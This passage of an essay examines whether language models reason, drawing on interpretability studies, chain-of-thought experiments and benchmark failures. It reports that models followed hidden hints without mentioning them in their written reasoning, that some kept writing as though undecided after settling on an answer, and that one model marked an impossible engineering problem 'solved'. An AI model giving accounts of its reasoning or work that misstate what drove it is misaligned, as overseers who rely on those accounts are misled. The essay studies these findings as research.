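Mathematicians call this a Markov kernel. Training adjusts it to match text people have written, and nothing in the process enforces logic. Højer argues that a model that seems to follow a logical rule is reproducing regularities in its data. Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistician's sense of prediction from data, a much weaker sense than Boghossian's.

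Højer also proposes two ways to measure how closely a model's predictions respect logic. One is to change a problem in a way that shouldn't matter, such as renaming the people in a yes-or-no puzzle, and measure how far the probabilities move:

distance = ½ Σ |κ(y | x) − κ(y | x′)|

where x′ is the changed puzzle. If the model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10% before the change, and 70% and 30% after it, the distance is 0.2. The other is to check whether the model gives a probability close to 1 to a conclusion that follows by a rule, such as "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q". Training guarantees neither result, and language models often fail such tests.

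However, a SAT solver is also a fixed mapping from lists of clauses to answers. That description is correct, but it would also fit a lookup table, and it leaves out the propagation and learned clauses that are the reason for saying the solver reasons. Højer's argument therefore shows that a model's logic comes without a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the model has no logic.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, consider inference to the best explanation, which means comparing possible explanations and accepting the one that best fits the evidence. Someone who finds a broken lock, footprints by the window and their laptop missing might infer a burglary rather than a friend borrowing the laptop, because a burglary also explains the broken lock. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a chatbot might mention a weak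 battery and thick engine oil, then conclude that the battery is the likelier cause. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model has only learned what people usually write about such cars, including that they usually end with the most probable cause. It proposes explanations without testing them, and tends to offer one even when a careful person would ask for more information.

This may well be what happens with the car, a problem many people have written about. But Floridi and colleagues rely on sample answers and a general account of how models generate text. Neither shows whether the network weighed the battery against the oil, and a model that did could write the same answer.

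### What training leaves open

Both arguments come close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because they treat the task a network was trained on as a description of everything it does. Training rewards correct predictions, however the network makes them. Sometimes the best way to predict the next token is to calculate it, as in Chiang's example of a file containing a million sums.

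In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticise a blunter version, which they call "just an X" scepticism. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a model can be an autocomplete program without being only that. A more careful sceptic might add that autocompletion fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that the claim assumes its conclusion if "everything" excludes understanding and answering from the start.

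The second part of their reply is hasty. A sceptic could choose a neutral fact, such as that the model writes "Austin" after a certain question, and try to explain it by word statistics alone. That would be a fair argument, but it implies a prediction about the network that researchers can test. The sceptics are right that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of reasoning. Exposing the fallacy removes an objection but does not show that a model takes any steps.

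### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also examines how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, then recall its capital. The model took similar steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". At the same time, the model used a memorised link between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" that skipped Texas.

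The researchers traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model, so they then tested them in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the question, so the answer must have depended on the intermediate features representing the state.

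Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Their examples show that a deployed model can take such steps, but not how often it does.

A 2026 study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested more examples on newer deployed models. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. They used these patterns to identify words that a model's internal state was close to, including words it never wrote. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they found the pattern for "spider" in its middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's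 answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 questions of this kind, replacing the unspoken middle step with another one produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", in which case the researchers would simply have inserted the answer. To check this, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model uses that step to find the answer.

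The researchers found a longer chain when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The results 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In this example, later steps used earlier results within a single forward pass, without written working.

Each step could still be called a learned association, since the model has presumably memorised that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital, as most people who answer the question have. The researchers tested whether the model can also use the middle result for other purposes by making the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. With France and China, all the answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, a swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers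 doubled its strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only faintly present. So different questions use the middle result in the same format, at least for countries, but the method does not capture everything the model uses.

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that a model without these patterns still converses normally but loses its higher-order functions. The sceptics may therefore be right about much fluent text but wrong about questions that take several steps. The researchers compare the patterns to a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on whether the model has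 experiences.

Other groups have found similar middle steps in other models. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies attention heads in open Qwen and Llama models that carry the connecting item in a two-step question. Strengthening the heads specific to a language raised accuracy on questions the models had got wrong in that language. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the swaps to models that also accept images. One model was shown a Canadian flag and asked about the division containing the country's capital, and it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". After the researchers changed its representation of the country, it answered "Athens, Attica", so both the city and the division now matched Greece.

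### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Because a language model writes one token at a time, one might expect it to look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued:

His hunger was like a starving rabbit

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time, usually changing the rest of the line to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line about the peaceful night.

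"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding planned words in only about half of the poems examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. It is also unclear whether the model compares the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" by where each would lead. The model had both words available and used one, which is weaker evidence of choice than the Sokoban network's rejection of blocked routes.

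*What's the plan?* (2026) requires evidence of two stages to establish that a model plans. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance. In backward planning, that word influences the ones before it, as when a model writes "an" because "elephant" is coming. The study reports planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in the network where a probe can detect the coming rhyme from places where replacing the internal state changes that rhyme.

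*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less backward planning in Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models. In the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the planned rhyme changed the word at the end of the line and some of the words before it. The researchers then gave those altered words to the same models without changing the plan. If the words had led strongly to the new rhyme, the models should have completed it, but they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only poems that the models had rhymed successfully. These models seem to choose a rhyme early but do little to lead up to it.

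Newer Claude models sometimes plan a rhyme before they reach it. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". When researchers changed the planned "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

### Following a chain of variables

Recalling a capital depends on particular facts, so it is not the best test of a general rule. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, avoided this by using short programs in which the names mean nothing. Here is a simple example of the kind:

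k = 2

p = 7

m = k

q = p

r = q

The value of r is 7, because the program sets r to q, q to p and p to 7. The lines about k and m are distractions. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on programs with chains of up to four steps, and tracked how its method changed during training.

At first, the network guessed numbers at random. It then learned a shortcut of favouring assignments near the start of the program, which would often give the wrong answer here. Finally, it developed a procedure that follows the chain. Attention heads pass information from one line to the next according to how the program connects them, whatever the letters and numbers are. Wu and colleagues confirmed this by changing the network's internal states.

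Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of what Shea means by a general rule. It is also a counterexample to the claim that training on prediction can produce only associations, since this network started with something like an association and replaced it. But the researchers built the training data around a single task, and a model trained on ordinary text gets no such concentrated training. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that ordinary language models do something related in certain tasks, attaching a kind of internal label to each person or object and the same label to its properties. Whether either mechanism counts as a bare inferential transition depends on whether its internal states have parts that combine as words do, which nobody has settled.

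### Syllogisms and believable conclusions

Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked for a logical rule in models trained on ordinary text. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), they studied syllogisms such as:

All A are B.

All B are C.

Therefore, all A are …

The correct continuation is C. Researchers found a circuit that suppresses B, the term that appears in both premises, while "mover heads" carry the relevant information to the end of the text. They showed that this circuit was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written in letters by altering and disabling parts of the network. They found it across several forms of syllogism and in models of different designs and sizes.

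The circuit is general in Shea's sense because it works whatever A, B and C are. It is less certain that the circuit is logical, because a rule that only dropped the repeated term would also lead from "All A are B" and "Some B are C" to "Some A are C", which doesn't follow.

With ordinary words in place of letters, the models' knowledge of the world interfered. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the interference comes from additional attention heads that encode beliefs. Consider this argument:

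All squirrels are animals. Some animals live in trees. Therefore, some squirrels live in trees.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. This is easy to see if squirrels are replaced with sharks. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, and they call this a content effect.

People also do better on the Wason selection task when it has familiar content. In the abstract version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over A and 7, but most people overlook the 7. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, most people correctly check both the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

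Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues that found the same effects in language models. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that extends the finding to other rules of logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found a significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

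A content effect therefore can't show that a system doesn't reason, unless people don't reason either. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about errors in general, and call the mistaken inference the performance–existence fallacy. Children give bizarre answers, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Still, similar errors are not evidence of similar mechanisms, and the errors matter when someone relies on a model to check an argument.

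A competition in 2026 measured the problem by asking systems to judge syllogisms and reducing their scores for content effects:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system that ignores believability gets a score equal to its accuracy. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry that translated each sentence into a logical formula and used Prover9, the successor to McCune's Otter, to decide whether the argument was valid. Prover9 cannot favour a believable conclusion, because it has no beliefs about the subject matter, but its answer still depends on a correct translation.

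### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players flip any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the disc they just placed and another of their own. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. Someone given only a list of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, must therefore keep track of many colour changes to know which moves are legal.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The model has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, and it learned from 20 million games without the rules or any picture of a board. It nearly always predicts a legal move. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the model's internal state, with an error rate of 1.7%.

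Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this doesn't yet show that the network represents the board. A powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the network's state and then compute the board from that list. So Li and colleagues edited the state to change the colour of a square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have memorised.

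Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues made the result more convincing. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by its color. With these labels, a much simpler probe, which only computes weighted sums, could read the board accurately. Such a probe has little ability to compute the flips itself.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the claim against a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The share of the remaining gap that a probe closes is

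(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The simple probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap. The baseline was already right about most squares, but the probe also recovered nearly all the information that the flips add, so the network must have tracked the flips from the moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure, updating the board and then using it to find legal moves. But Millière and Buckner cite studies suggesting that the network does this with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. It seems to have learned many separate rules for particular board arrangements, instead of the single procedure that a programmer would write and apply along every line of squares. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar bag of heuristics for arithmetic.

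Othello-GPT therefore does well on representation and less well on generality. There is also no evidence that it uses its representation of the board to play out future moves, as Leela does to some extent. Its training required only legal moves, which didn't require looking further ahead. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce a usable internal model of a situation, but because the network learned only Othello, it doesn't show that a chatbot builds one for each situation it writes about.

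### Representations and beliefs

On Broome's account, reasoning operates on attitudes such as beliefs, so it matters whether a state like "Texas" in Claude is part of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein split this into two questions, whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act on those representations. They answer yes to the first because they find that models' internal states meet five conditions from theories of mental representation: the states carry information, affect the output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection, in this case training. They leave the second question open because a model's answers may not be stable enough across situations to be best explained by its goals.

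Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the common objection that a model trained only on text has no contact with what the words refer to. They argue that cats cause people to write about cats, and those texts affect the model, so there is a causal connection, though a long one. Hauser makes a similar remark about blind people who know that fire engines are red.

Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular noun. If its internal state also encodes the noun as plural, and correcting that state corrects the verb, there is some evidence that the model misrepresented the noun. Finding a state that affects the output would not be enough to establish misrepresentation.

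A belief has to be about something that can be true or false, such as Dallas being in Texas, so a representation of Texas alone is not a belief. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that were meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. When they gave the probes negated versions of statements like those in training, the probes did worse than chance. The probes were apparently detecting something that usually accompanies true sentences, rather than truth itself. Their failure doesn't show that the models lack beliefs, but it does mean that nobody can yet read beliefs from a network as reliably as they can read the squares of an Othello board.

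Cappelen and Dever don't think the answer depends on such methods, and their book has a section called "Why Mechanistic Interpretability Can't Help Us Discover Mental States of LLMs". They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that answering a question requires understanding it, and that anything that understands also has beliefs, goals and the rest of a mind. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because people attributed beliefs to one another long before they knew about neurons. But Block's conversation machine, which only looks up its replies, also answers questions, so by the same argument it would seem to have a mind too.

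## The steps a reasoning model writes out

Claude Opus 4.5 can calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 within a single forward pass, but a long enough calculation would need more layers than the model has. Writing out the working removes this limit because on each pass the model also reads what it has written so far, so it can take more steps in sequence and keep results in the text. Once it has written "4 + 17 = 21", the next pass can start from 21. This does not show that a model actually uses its text this way, or that the text helps because of its content.

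### How writing adds steps

Suppose a pointer on a dial with 60 positions turns forward 17 positions, then 50, then 8. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so one can add them to get 75, then subtract 60 for the full circle to get 15. A transformer can do this in one forward pass, even for a long list of turns, because it can combine many numbers at once.

A dodecahedron, a solid with twelve five-sided faces, also has 60 positions, since 60 rotations leave it filling the same space. But one can't simply add up a list of its rotations, because swapping two of them usually changes the final position. The natural method is to work through the rotations in order, using each position to find the next.

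In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers puzzles with the same mathematical structure as these two. Networks that had learned to write down the current position after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations without error. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 positions. Networks trained to answer without writing anything could keep track of about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. On the dial puzzle, they needed no written steps even for 128 turns.

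Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a transformer gains from writing. If the input is n tokens long, the gain depends on how many tokens the transformer may write before it answers:

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input |
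| About log n | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Anything a finite state machine can solve, and some harder problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |

The dodecahedron puzzle belongs in the third row. It works like the game guard that switches between patrol, attack and flee, but has 60 states instead of three. According to a widely held conjecture, no circuit of fixed depth can solve such puzzles at every length.

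The theorem describes an idealised transformer with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights. A fixed power of n can also be very large. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is already a million. Still, the theorem is a reason to reject the argument that a transformer cannot reason through a long problem because it has a fixed number of layers. The number of layers limits the computation in a single pass, and a model that writes out its steps makes many passes.

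He and his colleagues also tried the rotation puzzle on Qwen3-32B, an ordinary reasoning model. With its full text, it solved 62% of lists of four rotations and 29% of lists of eight. With filler in place of the text, it never solved more than 3%. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, since a network with only eight layers can learn to follow far more than four rotations. Qwen also did just as badly on the dial puzzle without its text. It had apparently never learned to do either puzzle without writing. A model's need for its text therefore depends on its training as well as on the problem.

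### How models learn to write the steps

In 2022 researchers found that language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included worked examples or told the model to think step by step. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, as an automated version of this trick.

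Developers often start by training a model on solutions that people have written out in full, which teaches it the format. Most of the improvement comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek R1 as its example. The model attempts many problems, each time writing intermediate text and then an answer. A program checks the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the texts that ended in correct answers more likely.

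The checking program tests only the answer, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number earns the same reward as a sound one. An early version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its text. DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English examples, and Kambhampati and colleagues report that its accuracy then fell. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* mentions other training methods, in which people rank solutions for their logic or a program also checks the intermediate steps. But when training rewards only the answer, it favours text that helps the model reach the right answer, whether or not the text is true or makes sense to a reader.

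### Dots, and records of the wrong maze

Writing extra text can help a model even when the text carries no information. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that transformers could do just as well on some problems by writing a string of dots instead of a chain of thought. Each dot gives the network one more position at which to compute. To find out whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100, for example, the network could check a different pair at each dot and then combine the results.

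This would not work for a long list of rotations, because the computation at each dot would need the result from the previous one. He and colleagues explain that dots make the computation wider but not deeper, so they help only with problems whose parts can be solved simultaneously. Whether dots help also depends on the training. When Pfau and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of dots and written steps, the dots gave no benefit on longer problems.

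*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that large current models also carry out several steps of computation while they process meaningless tokens, such as dots or a simple count like "1 2 3 4 5". The paper recovers intermediate results from the models' internal states at those tokens and finds that the models use them. A model that writes meaningless text may therefore still be reasoning, through steps inside the network that don't appear in the text.

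Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested text that looks meaningful but has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Some networks were trained only on mazes and correct paths. Others were also given, before each path, a record of the squares and costs considered by A*, the search method that the planner in F.E.A.R. uses. The researchers then trained another set on shuffled records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

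The networks trained only on paths solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Those trained with the correct records solved 79.9%, and those trained with records from the wrong maze solved 83.3%. On another type of maze, made by placing walls at random, the networks trained with wrong records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct ones. The networks trained with wrong records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

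Even networks trained on correct records sometimes found a path after writing an invalid search. On mazes with random walls, 81.1% of their correct paths followed a valid record. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised their accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell to 43.4%. The length of a record also didn't reflect the difficulty of the maze. On an empty grid, where the route is obvious, a network trained on complicated mazes often wrote until it ran out of space.

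These results are strong evidence that text can help without describing a working method. They are weaker evidence about what a network does when its text does describe one. A network trained only on irrelevant records can learn to treat them as other networks treat dots, but one trained on relevant records may learn to use their content. The network also writes its answer, the path, one move at a time, so the answer itself provides some serial steps. The group did find a similar pattern in pretrained Llama and Qwen models that it fine-tuned to answer questions. Training on incorrect steps led to more correct answers than training on correct ones.

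### Which steps change the answer

To find out whether a model uses a particular step, one can alter the step and see what happens to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this by slightly changing the numbers in a step and then making the model answer at once. They calculated a score for each step:

score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is how much altering a step lowers the probability of the model's original answer when the earlier steps are intact. S is the same measurement when the researchers have also changed the numbers in all the earlier steps. The score is the average of N and S. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 90% to 70% with the earlier steps intact, and from 50% to 10% with them changed. N is 0.2 and S is 0.4, so the score is 0.3.

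In an updated version of the study that covers models from 2026, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for competition mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps barely reduced its accuracy, but deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly. The researchers also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 solutions they had shortened by deleting low-scoring steps. It then used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732, and still got 88% right.

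A low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored a step. The model might have recalculated a changed number that contradicted an earlier line, or it might have worked out the same number twice. Measuring S as well as N accounts for some of this, since a correct step can still lead to the right answer when earlier steps contain errors. The deletion test is more convincing because the model managed without the deleted steps. It is equally good evidence that the remaining steps mattered.

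In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue 50 times from the points before and after each step in its text, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. It first wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, which had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

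Such turning points were rare. For Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking mode switched off, 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Hard problems almost always had at least one such step, and easy problems had fewer. But a step can be necessary without being a turning point. If a model always works out each part of a logical formula correctly, no single part changes its chance of success, even though it would fail if it got one wrong.

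The same point weakens another of the study's conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write, but this doesn't follow, because each of the 50 continuations included the rest of the working. Before a pupil who is good at column addition writes anything, we can predict that they will probably get a sum right, but they still have to do the sum.

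*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could read the final answer from the model's internal state long before the text revealed it. The model had settled on an answer but kept writing as though it had not. Stopping it early saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On difficult, multistep science questions, stopping early saved at most 30%, and the researchers call what the models did there genuine reasoning.

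DeepSeek's paper presented remarks such as "aha" as signs of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reject that reading because a model has no lasting internal state that could suddenly change, and each pass differs from the last only by one extra token. Yet Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks, and backtracking, occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe detected a large shift in the answer the model favoured. The remarks therefore often accompany a real change, although they may not cause it. Zhao and colleagues found that some steps in which a model checks its own work have no effect.

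Removing the whole text has a much larger effect than removing parts of it. A study by He and colleagues replaced the finished text of four open models with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on harder problems from AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students. These models could not find most of the answers without first writing something relevant.

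However, part of the drop occurs because the finished text usually states the answer. Given only the first half of its text, Qwen got 33% of the AIME problems right, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of them. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence with the answer. The test shows that the models depended on their text as a whole, but not which earlier lines helped produce the answer.

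### What the text leaves out

A model's text can also omit what determined its answer. Du and colleagues describe experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) that put a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

Du and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen3-1.7B. They chose 100 stories about personal conflicts in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and added a hint that the author was not. The model gave the suggested answer in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. At least one step clearly changed the probable answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% with it. In most cases the hint had already determined the answer, and the reasoning the model then wrote made no difference, even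 where it mentioned the hint.

People do this too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that the position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't know what influenced them and give a plausible reason instead. It would be strange to conclude from this that people never reason.

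The shoppers explained their choice after making it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise described how it had added 36 and 59 after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer as well as justify it. Millière and Buckner compare it to a proof written on paper by someone who relies on each line to write the next. They point out that a model's text need not work this way, and in the experiments with hints it clearly didn't.

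Text that the model uses may still be a poor account of how it works. *State over Tokens* (Mosh Levy and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the written tokens are best understood as a state, meaning the information a computation needs to continue, and not as a log of what it has done. The carried 1 in column addition is an example of a state. The next column's sum depends on it, but it doesn't record whether the digits before it were 6 and 9 or 7 and 8. Similarly, a model might write "so x = 12" and rely on the 12 from then on, although it found the number by a method the text never mentions.

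### Is it thinking?

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models solve hard problems and that the text helps them do it. His objection is to calling the text a record of thinking, because this leads people to trust an answer on the strength of words that may have nothing to do with it. He told Quanta Magazine that the models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between matching patterns and reasoning, but closer to matching patterns. On this view, the text works like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, and it hardly matters what the words are. Kambhampati and colleagues express the idea as an inequality. For a task T, there is some added text A for which

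P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

and training teaches the model to write such an A for itself.

The inequality is plausible, but it would also hold if A were the first half of a correct proof, so it isn't evidence for mumbling over reasoning. The claim that the words hardly matter fits the mazes and the dots, but not the rotation puzzle. There the network has to write the correct position after each rotation, and if random tokens replace those positions, its answers are no better than guesses. It also couldn't retrieve the answer to a random list of 128 rotations from memory, since there are 60¹²⁸ such lists.

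In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie draw almost the opposite conclusion. They treat understanding as optional and hold that a model is reasoning if it imitates thinking out loud well enough to solve new problems. Children learn much of their reasoning by copying others before they grasp the principles. Kempt and Lavie emphasize that a model can use information from its own output to correct itself, which a parrot cannot do with the words it repeats. They acknowledge that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

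That argument is strongest where experiments show that the model uses its own output. When altering a step changes the answer, the imitated step serves the same function as it would for a person. When a model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer, it imitates only the appearance of reasoning. Under Kempt and Lavie's position, then, some passages count as reasoning and others don't, sometimes within the same response. *Beyond Rationalization*, a position paper about logic problems, sets a stricter standard and counts a chain of thought as reasoning only if it corresponds to a computation that a solver could run. A list of positions after each rotation would pass, but most of what a model writes about a geometry problem would first need translating into a form that a solver could run.

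Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further than Kempt and Lavie. Quanta asked him whether one of the company's models had used a proof checker such as Lean to solve a famous geometry problem. He replied that people don't use Lean when they reason, and added, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would." As evidence, he said OpenAI had published the chain of thought.

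OpenAI had released a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians also publish tidied proofs that leave out the dead ends, and such a proof can establish that a result is true without showing how anyone found it. To learn whether the model reasoned as a person would, researchers would have to alter its original text and see whether the proof changed, as they have done with open models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' original text private.

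## Failures on simple puzzles and proofs of open problems

Outside researchers have to judge the leading companies' best models mainly by their answers. In 2026 language models solved famous open problems in mathematics, yet several leading models failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence" (Bhatia, 2026, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*).

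### What right and wrong answers show

Performance on a task can differ from competence, the underlying ability. A tired accountant may get a sum wrong, and a pupil who can't add may copy the right answer. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models. A model may pass a test because similar questions were in its training data, or because some superficial feature correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

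*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a clear case of competence without performance. Twelve models were given engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of which specified loads or speeds that the object could not withstand. Claude Opus 5 calculated the limit precisely in all ten questions that asked only for the limit. When a question asked for a full set of results, it rejected just 1 of 20 impossible beams. Most of the beams it failed to reject would have been possible under a different reading of the problem, but it also accepted five of the six that were impossible on either reading. In one reply it stated that the load was beyond the point of collapse, but still gave a bending moment for the beam after unloading and marked the problem "solved".

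Yang and Wang then asked Opus 5 only whether each load or speed was possible. It rejected all 40 impossible designs in a new set and none of the possible ones, so it could recognize impossible designs better than its full answers had suggested. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original tests even when the question asked for full results.

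Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that individual failures can't prove that a model is unable to reason. But a pattern of failures can show how far an ability extends. For example, if a pupil adds three-digit numbers correctly but guesses at anything longer, we learn the limits of the pupil's method.

### Familiar problems with small changes

If a model has memorised the answers to a type of problem, a small change to the problem should lower its score. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes several such tests in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. In one, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 about an invented programming language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that positions in a list start from 1 instead of 0. In the list "orange, banana, apple", item 1 is therefore the orange in ThonPy but the banana in Python.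 GPT-4 was very accurate at predicting what Python programs would print, but much less accurate with ThonPy. It also did worse at judging whether chess moves were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions.

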